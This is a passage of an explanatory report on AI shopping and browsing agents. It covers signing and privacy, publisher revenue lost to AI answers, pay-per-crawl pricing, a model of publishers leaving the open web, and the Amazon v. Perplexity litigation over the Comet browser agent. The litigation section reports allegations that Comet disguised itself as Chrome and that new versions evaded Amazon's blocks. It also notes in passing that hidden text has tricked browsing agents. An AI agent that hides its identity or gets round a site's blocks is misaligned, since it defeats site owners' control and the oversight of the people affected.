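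### What identification costs the user

Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents and how identification affects the people they serve. For a site that only wants to limit traffic, the vendor's identity is usually enough. With a large vendor, this also gives the user some privacy, because the site sees the same signature for many people.

People who run their own agents don't have this protection. If Ana hosts an open-source agent on her own domain, it signs every request with a key that only she uses. Every site she visits receives the same directory address, so together the sites could reconstruct much of what she reads and buys. Replacing the key doesn't help, because the address stays the same. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can be used to track that person, and they prefer keys that represent a company or a role. They say agents meant to stay anonymous should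 use a different protocol.

Ana could join a cooperative or a hosting service that signs requests for many users. That would hide her among its members, but it would also add another intermediary, and sites could block her because of what other members do. If she leaves her agent's requests unsigned, some sites will refuse them.

Supporters of anonymous tokens reply that the web offers little anonymity as it is. Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, says in Pipeline's report that automated traffic is already pushing sites towards identity checks, CAPTCHAs, paywalls and "invasive tracking". A token that reveals one fact is an improvement on silent fingerprinting only if sites stop fingerprinting visitors who present one, and using tokens doesn't prevent sites from continuing.

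Sites need to know less about an agent when its actions are easier to limit or reverse. The limits Loosemore recommends, and a way to undo a transaction, work even when an agent has no credentials. A hotel can accept a booking from almost any agent if it holds the room for an hour and charges the card only after Ana confirms by email. It would need much stronger proof before letting an unknown agent buy a non-refundable week in August.

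## Market data and economic models: who pays for pages that agents read

A site that can identify the company behind an agent can also bill that company. Suppose a magazine page earns 10 dollars per thousand human views, or one cent per view, and loses 30% of its views to agents. For every thousand views it used to get, it now gets 700 and earns 3 dollars less. If each agent fetch replaces one human view, the magazine can recover the 3 dollars by charging one cent for each of the 300 fetches.

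The 30% doesn't affect the fee. If agents took 60% of the views, the magazine would have twice as much income to recover, but also twice as many fetches to charge for. The fee depends only on what a view earns and how many views an average fetch replaces:

```
fee per fetch = income per view × views replaced per fetch
```

| What one fetch replaces | Fetches behind 300 lost views | Break-even fee |
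|---|---|---|
| One view | 300 | 1 cent |
| Three views, because the reader would have opened two more articles | 100 | 3 cents |
| Fifty views, because the vendor stores the page and answers 50 people from it | 6 | 50 cents |
| A twentieth of a view, because the agent opens 20 pages where its user would have opened one | 6,000 | 0.05 cents |

The magazine can't tell which row applies, because its logs record the fetch but not what the reader would have done otherwise. The fee also rises if some agents avoid paying. If only one fetch in four is paid for, the one-cent fee becomes four cents.

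### Visits lost to AI answers

The best measurements of lost visits come from studies of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries placed above many search results. Like agents, they let people get an answer without opening a page. In a randomised experiment cited by *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and didn't make users more satisfied.

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, cites a lower estimate of about 15% for Wikipedia articles. The two results may be compatible, because this one covers an article's whole daily traffic, including visitors who don't come from Google. Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, but *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) warns that fewer visits may eventually reduce the supply of content even on sites that earn nothing from visits.

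Links inside the summaries make up for little of this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from 900 US adults and found that they clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to a summary.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on ChatGPT. The study followed US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. This gap overstates the loss of visits to websites because many ChatGPT sessions, such as those where someone wanted help with a letter, would never have led to one. ChatGPT's rate rose during the study from 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%.

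Sites that depend on advertising did worst, with a share of ChatGPT's referrals 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's. Reference works, software tools and subscription sites had a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's. Households that started using ChatGPT also made about 39% fewer ordinary searches 20 to 30 weeks later. Shi and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused this, because people choose when to start using it. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to users without accounts, ordinary searches didn't detectably change overall, but they fell by 36% among people who had searched relatively little before.

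According to *terms.txt* (2026), Anthropic's crawlers requested about 70,900 pages for each visit the company sent back to websites in one week of June 2025, and fewer than 2,000 in July 2026. The last part of the drop, from about 4,600, came as Anthropic split its traffic among separately named programs, so it may partly reflect a change in what Cloudflare counts. A magazine can't use either number to work out what to charge, because both include pages crawled for training.

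### Why shops may gain

A shop loses nothing if a customer asks an assistant which headphones to buy and then buys them from the shop. Adobe's analytics software tracks visits to US retail sites. The table uses Adobe's data to show how much more likely people who click a link in an AI service are to buy than visitors from elsewhere. It combines figures from Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) with earlier Adobe figures from *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026).

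| Date | Visits from AI links that ended in a purchase, compared with other visits |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 9% fewer |
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% more |
| September 2026 | 90% more |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% more |

On Cyber Monday 2026, a visit from an AI link also brought in 103% more revenue than other visits.

Kaiser and Schulze's *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* seems to contradict this. Across 973 shops, they found that visitors from ChatGPT were less likely to buy than visitors from every other channel except paid social media. But their data end in August 2025, when Adobe also found that AI visitors bought less often, and the purchase rate for ChatGPT visitors was rising. ChatGPT sent less than 0.2% of the shops' traffic. If that share has roughly doubled since, in line with the 91% annual growth that Adobe reports, it is still well below 1%.

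Someone who has already compared headphones in ChatGPT reaches a store's site closer to a decision and might have bought them anyway, so a high purchase rate doesn't mean that assistants create sales.

On the other hand, counting links misses most of an assistant's influence. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, matched people's conversations with assistants to their later visits to twenty large retailers. After an assistant recommended a shop or one of its products, 89% of the visits to that shop over the next day showed no sign of the assistant's link. More than half followed a web search, often for the product's name. People visited the recommended product within a day after 2.07% of answers, compared with 0.02% in earlier weeks. (Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which sells services to brands that want to appear in AI answers.)

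All these visits are by people. Purchases by agents are still rare. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, about 0.05% of the $40 billion it processed over the same days a year earlier (Landymore, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, 2026). In the network of the fraud-prevention company Forter, agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 season, and their orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases (Forter, *Agentic BFCM*, 2026). The increase is so large mostly because agents placed so few orders in 2025. Only 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them, although 54% have used it for some shopping task (Wahba, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 2026).

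An agent can still cost a shop money if the shop also earns from sponsored listings and impulse purchases. Suppose 3% of human visits to a headphone shop end in a purchase that makes 10 euros of profit, which averages 30 cents per visit. Suppose sponsored listings and impulse purchases add 5 cents per visit. An agent that ignores both has to buy on 3.5% of its visits to earn the shop as much per visit as a person does.

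An agent that compares twenty shops and always buys from one of them would pass easily, because 5% of its shop visits would end in a purchase. But Microsoft Clarity detected purchases in only 0.2% of agent sessions in November. At that rate, an agent's visit is worth 2 cents, though Clarity may have missed some purchases and some people may have returned later to buy.

The people in Iannelli and Ai's study kept browsing after they reached the shop, and they looked at two or more products slightly more often than on their other visits. The shop can therefore still sell them something extra, such as a case for their headphones. It mostly loses that chance if the agent completes the purchase itself. Marketplaces that sell prominent positions to brands have even more to lose, which is one reason Amazon resists outside agents.

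### Blocking agents where there are advertisements

On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare introduced defaults for new domains that follow this difference between magazines and shops. They block agents only on pages with advertisements and do not block search crawlers. According to Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic*, owners can choose separately for search, agent and training visits whether to allow them, block them everywhere or block them only on pages with advertisements.

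Many owners never change a default, so how widely the setting is used will be weak evidence of what they want. Because the setting applies only to new domains, it will take time to affect much of the web.

Blocking restores the magazine's income only if the user then visits the page. If the agent reads a competitor's review instead, the magazine still loses the view, and the user never sees its name in the answer. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compared news publishers that started blocking AI crawlers at different times and found that blocking was followed by about 7% fewer weekly visits. The study covers crawlers and a period before AI search was widespread, so blocking agents on a few pages could have a different effect. Still, it suggests that refusing AI visitors can reduce a site's traffic.

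Google is particularly hard to refuse because it supplies about 88% of referral traffic, according to *terms.txt*, and uses one crawler for both search and AI. In August, PPC Land reports, Cloudflare announced that companies with these mixed-use crawlers would have to disclose more or be blocked on sites that refuse training. In September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation for these crawlers under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, alongside the setting that admits them for search but refuses training.

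"Accountable" here means accountable to the site's owner, so a company can earn the label without giving users any way to check what its agent did for them.

Cloudflare has also started to fix the mismatch that audits found between robots.txt and the filters. Cloudflare's *Say it once* (2026) describes a feature that rewrites robots.txt to match the site owner's settings. Agents that read the file will at least know in advance whether a site will block them.

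### Charging for each page

A site can also offer to sell the page. The web's basic protocol, HTTP, has long reserved status code 402, "Payment Required", but sites hardly ever used it. Under Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, which began in 2025, a crawler that requests a page gets this code and a price. If its operator accepts, the crawler requests the page again and includes the amount it will pay. The server then sends the page, and Cloudflare collects the money for the owner. The crawler has to sign its requests so that an impostor can't charge its crawling to another company.

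A fixed card fee of 30 cents is more than a one-cent charge, so small payments need to be combined or made through a method with very low fees. x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, takes the second approach. It also uses code 402, but the agent sends a small payment in digital currency with its second request and doesn't need an account with the site or Cloudflare. This could help small open-source agents, which might find it easier to pay a cent than to establish a reputation.

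With Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a page's owner publishes a machine-readable licence that sets a price for each crawl or for each answer that uses the page. The site's robots.txt file can link to this licence. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that shared marketplaces such as RSL and TollBit could support a fairer market.

There is little public data on what these schemes pay. According to The Next Web (2026), Cloudflare is turning Pay Per Crawl into "Pay Per Use", which pays publishers when their content shapes an AI answer, and its early partners are the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com. The early partners don't include the vendors of the most active agents, such as OpenAI and Meta.

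Nobody knows the right prices either. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) points out that Cloudflare's marketplace and a similar one from Amazon Web Services let publishers set a price but don't help them find a good one. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) tests pricing methods in a simulation that assumes AI companies value an article at 0.4 cents for each time their crawlers have fetched it. But those fetches were free, so 250 downloads of an article don't show that the crawler's operator would pay a dollar for it.

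Paying per answer lets a publisher earn more when one fetch serves fifty readers, but someone then has to divide the money among the sources. Peyronnet discusses the Shapley value, which pays each source its average contribution over every order in which the sources could have been added. If a fact is worth one cent to an answer, a magazine that is the only source for it gets the whole cent, while twenty magazines that all have it get a twentieth of a cent each. Original reporting would therefore earn much more than rewritten news, at least until competitors copied it.

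### Licences and login walls

Large publishers can negotiate directly. OpenAI has signed licensing deals with News Corp, the Financial Times, Le Monde, Axel Springer and others. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) warns that small publishers struggle to get similar deals. Time also has a deal, and it sells advertisements that it shows only to AI visitors.

Licences also favour large vendors. If a licence costs 10 million dollars a year, a vendor with a billion users pays one cent per user, while one with a million users pays 10 dollars. A fee per fetch doesn't have this effect, because both vendors pay in proportion to what their users read. Users who want the option to switch agents should therefore prefer posted prices to private deals, unless large vendors negotiate secret discounts.

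A site can also put its pages behind a login and charge readers directly. Suppose a magazine earns $10,000 a month from ads on a million page views. If a login wall drives away 80% of the views, the magazine needs 1,600 subscribers at $5 a month to replace the lost $8,000. A well-known magazine may find that many, but a small travel blog probably won't.

For people who already subscribe to a magazine, the simplest arrangement may be for an agent in their own browser to read what they have paid for. The magazine has its money whether or not anyone looks at the page. But the agent could also copy the whole archive, so the magazine may limit how fast a subscriber's agent can read or forbid agents in its terms.

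### Who ends up paying

As an alternative to charging every agent, Bandara and colleagues propose that an agent should owe what the person it represents would owe. This works well for a subscription but badly for a free magazine, which gets attention instead of money from human readers and would get neither from an agent.

When the agent's vendor pays instead, the cost can be large. Someone who asks ten questions a day asks about 300 a month. If the assistant reads five pages per answer at one cent each, the monthly fees come to $15, three quarters of a $20 subscription. An assistant funded by advertising would need to earn $50 per thousand answers just to cover the fees, five times what the magazine earned per thousand views.

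Vendors would probably respond by raising prices, reading fewer pages or showing more advertisements. Each arrangement shifts the cost differently:

| Arrangement | Who pays first | Who is likely to bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per fetch or per answer | The agent vendor | Its users, through higher prices or less thorough answers |
| Licence | The agent vendor | Its users, with a heavier burden per person at small vendors |
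| Login wall | The reader | The reader |
| Commission on purchases | The shop | The shop's customers, including those who don't use agents |
| Advertising inside the assistant | The advertiser | The advertiser's customers, and users if the answers become biased |

Meta's agent Muse is free, and the company hopes to cover its costs with transaction fees from online purchases, according to Landymore. Meta therefore earns more when Muse's users buy something, and may earn most from shops that pay the highest commission. ChatGPT's advertising creates a similar conflict of interest. Publishers have no automatic claim on either kind of income, even if their reviews led to the purchase.

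### A model of publishers leaving the open web

Peyronnet's model describes what could happen if AI services keep most of the value of the pages they read. Each publisher chooses whether to stay open to AI crawlers or block them. It compares two incomes:

```
open:    r × (1 − e) × θ
closed:  ω × θ − κ
```

θ is the quality of the publisher's work, from 0 to 1, and e is the share of a page's value that the AI service keeps instead of sending a visitor. r is what search visitors are worth, ω is what subscriptions or licences are worth, and κ is the fixed cost of closing. The model assumes that r is larger than ω and ω is larger than κ.

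In Peyronnet's numerical example, r is 1, ω is 0.6 and κ is 0.3. The best publisher, with a quality of 1, would earn 0.3 behind a wall, so it leaves the open web once e passes 70%. A publisher with a quality of 0.5 would earn nothing behind a wall, so it always stays open. The best publishers therefore leave first, and the average quality of the open web falls.

The publishers that remain also earn less, so they produce less. Peyronnet assumes they also turn to content that dates quickly, because durable pages are the easiest for an AI service to use without sending visitors. When e is above a threshold, about 74% in the example, new content no longer makes up for what goes out of date, and the open collection shrinks towards nothing.

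An AI company that plans for the future would stop before that point. But if several companies use the same pages, each gets the full benefit of taking more, while all of them share the damage. The table shows the equilibrium rate, at which no company can gain by changing its own rate alone. The last column follows from the model's formula for the long-run volume of content.

| Number of AI companies | Share of value they keep (e) | Content left, as a share of the maximum |
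|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92% |
| 1 | 54% | 63% |
| 2 | 62% | 52% |
| 5 | 69% | 36% |
| 50 | 72% | 14% |

Peyronnet also shows that users can want more direct answers than is good for them. Even if they prefer a direct answer every time, the rate of direct answers that serves them best in the long run is no higher than the rate a single far-sighted company would choose. No user can fix this alone, because one person's clicks aren't enough to keep a publisher in business.

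### How well the model fits the data

In the audits, reputable news sites excluded AI programs far more often than unreliable ones did, which fits the prediction that good publishers leave first. The 7% loss of visits that Zhao and Berman measured supports the assumption that closing a site to AI programs harms its publisher. Neither result tests the more dramatic prediction that content production collapses above a threshold.

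We also don't know how close the web is to such a threshold. If the share of value that AI services keep equals the share of visits they replace, it would be 15% based on the Wikipedia estimate and 38% based on the Google experiment. Comparing ChatGPT's referral rate with Google's gives 83%, which is too high because many ChatGPT sessions don't replace a search. The thresholds of 70% and 74% come from numbers that Peyronnet picked to illustrate the model, so the real thresholds could be very different.

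In this model, a lack of visible damage may be misleading. In the example, subscriptions pay more per unit of quality than search visitors once e passes 40%, but the cost of closing keeps every publisher open until e reaches 70%. The best publishers would then begin to leave.

Its main limitation is that it assumes all publishers depend on income from search visitors. Hotels, shops and software companies publish pages to sell something else, and many of them want AI systems to read those pages. They would keep publishing even if agents never sent them a visitor. A collapse would therefore mainly affect independent reviews and reporting, which agents need to check sellers' claims.

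The result about competition is unwelcome for users, who benefit from a choice of agents. But the model divides questions equally among the companies whatever they do, whereas a real company could attract users by paying for better sources, if users could see the difference. Peyronnet argues that paying publishers helps preserve content but doesn't remove each company's incentive to take more, so companies would also need to send publishers more visitors.

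Other models show that paying or helping one group can hurt another. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), a platform sells both human and AI-made content and earns more on the AI-made content. It sells as much of that content as it can without driving away a creator it depends on. Payments for training data can make creators willing to stay while the platform replaces more of their sales. A magazine that accepts a licence fee could face the same problem if the fee keeps it publishing while an AI assistant takes more of its readers.

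*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a shopping platform with three products of different quality. Sellers set their prices, and an AI assistant picks the product that gives its user the most value for money. When the platform's own selection is the best and worst products, adding the assistant always makes consumers better off and the platform less profitable. When the selection is the best two products, the effect depends on which equilibrium the sellers reach. This is consistent with marketplaces resisting outside agents, but the result assumes that the assistant works only for its user, and one that earns commissions might choose differently.

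### Cheap pages and good pages

Fees could also change which pages an agent reads. Suppose an agent is looking for a hotel in Lisbon, and a magazine charges one cent for its independent review while a hotel chain's guide to the city is free. The user benefits from the review, but the agent's vendor pays for it. If the vendor charges users a fixed monthly price, it makes more money when the agent reads the free guide, and the user may never notice that the agent skipped the review.

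A high price doesn't prove that a page is good. Peyronnet points out that prices favour quality only if the AI company can estimate what a page adds to the answer and refuses to pay more than that. A company that can't judge this might prefer free pages, and sellers who want to influence agents have the most reason to offer pages for free.

There is little direct evidence that agents already choose sources by price, since few of them pay for pages. Their incentive to do so will also vary with the task. Twenty reviews at one cent each would cost 20 cents, which is a lot for a casual question but very little for a 400-euro hotel booking. A vendor could let users set a budget for each task and show them which paid pages the agent skipped and what each one costs. Someone booking the hotel could then decide to buy a skipped review first.

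## Court rulings: may a site shut out a user's agent

Some sites would rather keep agents out than charge them, and if their filters fail they can go to court. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose built-in agent can shop for its user. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court decided that Amazon would probably lose under anti-hacking law, because the customer, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers. Amazon may still block Comet, and it has since turned to contract law.

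### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's own computer and works like Chrome until the user turns to its agent, the Assistant. The appeals court's opinion, the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), describes what follows when a customer asks for, say, headphones:

1. Comet requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
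3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next step.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity therefore receives pictures of Amazon's pages, including private account pages if the customer has logged in. But only the customer's browser contacts Amazon.

Amazon objects to Perplexity's agent concealing its identity as well as to its shopping. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) demanded that all AI agents act transparently in its store and accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the lawsuit alleges that Comet sent the same User-Agent string as Chrome. A distinct string would have let Amazon detect and block the agent. The judges treated Perplexity's decision not to send one as central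 to the dispute. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

### From the first complaint to the appeal

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began before Comet. Amazon alleges that in November 2024 a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that Perplexity agreed to stop when Amazon asked, then started again with Comet. Amazon detected Comet's agent in August 2025 and blocked it, but Amazon says Perplexity then released new versions that avoided detection.

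Amazon then sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that trespass is just as unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win the case and will probably suffer harm that a later payment can't repair. It must also show that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour the order.

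On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction, though she thought the case was close. She ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of password-protected Amazon accounts and to delete the data it had collected, according to Search Engine Land's *Court restricts Perplexity’s AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon*. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Three of the court's judges cancelled it on 4 August.

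Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continued in the district court.

### Who "accesses" Amazon's computers

The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon relied on the part that applies to "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Judge Chesney focused on authorisation, and thought Amazon's refusal was decisive even though customers had let Comet into their accounts. The appeals court did not address authorisation because it doubted that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

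The judges took their definition of "access" from *Van Buren*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search. In that case, the Supreme Court said access means entering a computer system or a particular part of it, such as a file or folder.

The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company but not a piece of software. They reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced," so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon. They also decided that Perplexity didn't use the tool to enter Amazon's computers, because the customer enters them with the tool's help, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't by itself amount to entry.

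Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's browser, Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without making Apple a visitor to the shop's website. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide where to go next, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant.

Amazon's reply is good, and the court doesn't fully answer it. The judges explain why software isn't a person but say much less about why the customer counts as the one using the tool. She may type a single sentence, and Perplexity's servers then work out the steps. The judges seem to have relied mostly on whose machine contacts Amazon. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads the decision similarly in *Tool or Intruder* (2026), stressing that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

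Each company had an earlier case that supported it. Amazon relied on *Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page, and as part of a promotion it caused messages to go out to its users' friends on Facebook. The users had agreed, but Facebook had told Power Ventures to stop, and the Ninth Circuit held the company liable for continuing. Perplexity had also continued, with its users' permission, after Amazon told it to stop. The judges replied that the earlier court had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook, and that the earlier court's account of the facts implied that Power Ventures had entered Facebook's servers.

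Perplexity relied on *BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court considered a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to its users and passed the data to a market-research company. The court didn't treat this as access to Facebook's computers. The Ninth Circuit found this case an imperfect comparison too, because the extension only recorded data, while Comet's agent moves around the site.

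Neither case settled the matter, so the judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation might make a customer who used Comet guilty of helping Perplexity break in, and they doubted that Congress had intended this.

The California law covers anyone who accesses a computer without permission or "causes" someone or something to access it. That wording seems a better fit than the federal law's for a company whose servers send the instructions. The judges granted that California's definition of access might be broader, but held that the customer was still responsible for the access. They spent only two paragraphs on the California law, so Amazon may have more room to argue under it than under the federal law.

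In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision as an important step in limiting *Power Ventures* but points out that the court didn't overrule it.

### How the court weighed the harms

Amazon argued that Comet would damage its goodwill with customers because the agent might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. The judges considered this evidence weak. They compared it with a case in which US Customs had held up goods that a company had already promised to large customers, who would obviously notice the delay. A worse shopping experience was harder to identify, and customers who had chosen an agent might blame the agent for it.

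Amazon's evidence on security was limited as well. Only one of the risks described by its expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said that the expert hadn't fully managed to reproduce the risks and that it had dealt with them anyway. The judges accepted that the Assistant might introduce some risk, but not enough to justify an injunction. (Researchers have tricked browsing agents with hidden text in many experiments, so better evidence may be available to the next company that sues.)

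The court also said that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology. The judges reached this view of the public interest largely because they thought Perplexity had probably broken neither law, so it isn't quite a finding that the public is better off if agents can shop anywhere. A judge who disagreed about access could weigh consumer choice differently.

### What Amazon can still do

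The judges assessed Amazon's chance of winning early in the case, based on the evidence so far. They wrote that they weren't creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Different facts about how much control Perplexity has over the Assistant could also change the result.

Comet does not have a right to enter Amazon's site either. The appeals court only cancelled an order against Perplexity, and nothing in its opinion requires Amazon to serve an agent it can recognise. Since the ruling, Amazon has also begun blocking Meta's new agent, Muse. The block started on 20 September, after Meta declined a request to leave Amazon out. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a pop-up that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions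 of Use". According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

The pop-up points to Amazon's other option, which is to regulate access through its terms of service. The judges said in a footnote that their decision doesn't prevent this. The day after it started blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin describes the complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. It also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon could prove that those servers had contacted Amazon's directly, the decision would lose its main factual support.

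Perplexity successfully argued that the customer is the person who accesses Amazon's store. If so, under contract law she is also the person who breaks a rule against using agents there, because she accepted Amazon's terms. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users. Amazon seems unlikely to sue large numbers of its own customers. It could more easily threaten to close their accounts, in which case they would lose their order history and saved details, but this would not directly harm Perplexity.

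Such terms can also be very broad. SiliconANGLE quotes Amazon's ban on "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". Read literally, this might cover a browser extension that tracks prices. Goldman warns that if more sites write such rules, people could accidentally get into serious legal trouble unless they check that they have permission to visit each site.

### An agent on the vendor's own servers

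Comet's design helped Perplexity, but many agents work differently. Meta (2026) runs Muse in its cloud, on a separate virtual computer for each user. That computer stores the user's data and passwords. When Muse opens a shop's page, the request comes from Meta's computer, not the user's.

| Agent | What contacts the shop | How well the court's reasoning fits |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant | The user's browser, on her own computer | Well, on the facts the judges considered |
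| Muse | A computer in Meta's cloud, set aside for one user | Partly: she gives the task, but Meta's machine makes the requests |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's servers | Partly, for the same reason |
| "Buy with Pro", as Amazon describes it | Perplexity, through accounts it managed | Badly: the customer wasn't using her own account |

Meta could argue that the location of the computer shouldn't matter. If the agent is a tool and the user decides what to do with it, she is still the one who accesses the shop, much as if she browsed from a rented computer. Goldman mentions a copyright case that would help, *Cablevision*. Customers of a television company recorded programmes on equipment that the company ran, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Muse asks its user before it buys anything, which is a fair equivalent of pressing the button.

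A shop could answer that Meta does much more than rent out a computer. Muse can keep working after its user closes the app. A second Meta program, Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, so Meta's software controls each request. Goldman also cites Ticketmaster's successful case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG passed their requests through a range of network addresses.

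The shop probably has the better argument under this decision, because the judges put heavy weight on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. It would still have to show that the vendor lacked authorisation. On that point, *Power Ventures* would help Amazon against Meta, because Amazon told Meta to stay out and Meta refused. An on-demand fetcher that reads only public pages would have a stronger defence. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit seriously doubted that a visitor needs authorisation, in the CFAA's sense, to read pages open to everyone.

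If courts draw this line, Amazon's lawsuit would make agents harder to keep out. Vendors will have a legal reason to move agents from the cloud to the user's own browser, where sites find them hardest to detect.

### The case for each side

Amazon's best argument is that a business should be able to choose which other businesses it deals with. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which sell airlines' seats. She said all of them should operate openly and respect a company's decision not to take part. The National Retail Federation, Airlines for America and two publishers' groups, the News/Media Alliance and Digital Content Next, filed briefs in the appeal, which the judges didn't discuss. Many of these groups' members sell through websites or earn money from visitors, so it matters to them whether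 a site may shut out agents.

The comparison with delivery apps fits some agents better than others. A delivery app shows a restaurant's menu inside its own service, and customers may blame the restaurant when the app gets something wrong. Comet's agent instead opens Amazon's own store in the customer's account. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that such an agent acts as its user and works with the same links, buttons and forms that she would. In that respect it is more like a friend who orders something for her, but unlike a friend, it does this for thousands of people and sends pictures of their accounts to a company.

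Perplexity says that customers may choose their own assistants and that Amazon wants to stop them to protect its advertising. Payments Dive quotes Perplexity's complaint that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results". Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot. It has also tested its own agent, "Buy For Me", which buys from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, but given these interests, protecting customers may not be its only reason for blocking agents.

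Civil-liberties groups were more concerned about the hacking law itself. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a joint brief urging the judges to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the two laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Another brief, from the EFF, Mozilla and three other organisations, may have affected the result more than any other. The judges quoted its explanation of how Comet works as the clearest account of the system, including the statement that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's.

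A shop can reasonably ask an agent to identify itself without having a good reason to turn it away. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and also wants to turn them away, so Perplexity has the same reason to hide as the small vendors in the audits. The court's decision doesn't remove that reason, because it protects an agent in the user's browser from one legal claim whether or not the agent identifies itself.

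### Airline tickets in European courts

European courts have dealt with an older form of this dispute, in which travel websites automatically collected Ryanair's fares and sold its tickets for a fee. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the operator of a price-comparison site had ticked a box to accept Ryanair's terms, which banned automated collection for commercial use. EU law gives users of a protected database certain rights that no contract can remove. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that these rights don't apply if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects the database, so its owner can restrict its use by contract, as far as national law allows.

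Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled more favourably for intermediaries in 2014, under unfair competition law. It decided that a travel site didn't unfairly obstruct an airline merely by ignoring such terms, but indicated that bypassing a technical barrier could be different.

Both cases involved companies that collected fares for many customers, not an agent in one customer's browser. If German courts applied the same distinction to agents, a shop that had only banned them in its terms would have a weaker case than one whose CAPTCHA the agent had bypassed.

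## Arguments about accountability: whom the agent answers to

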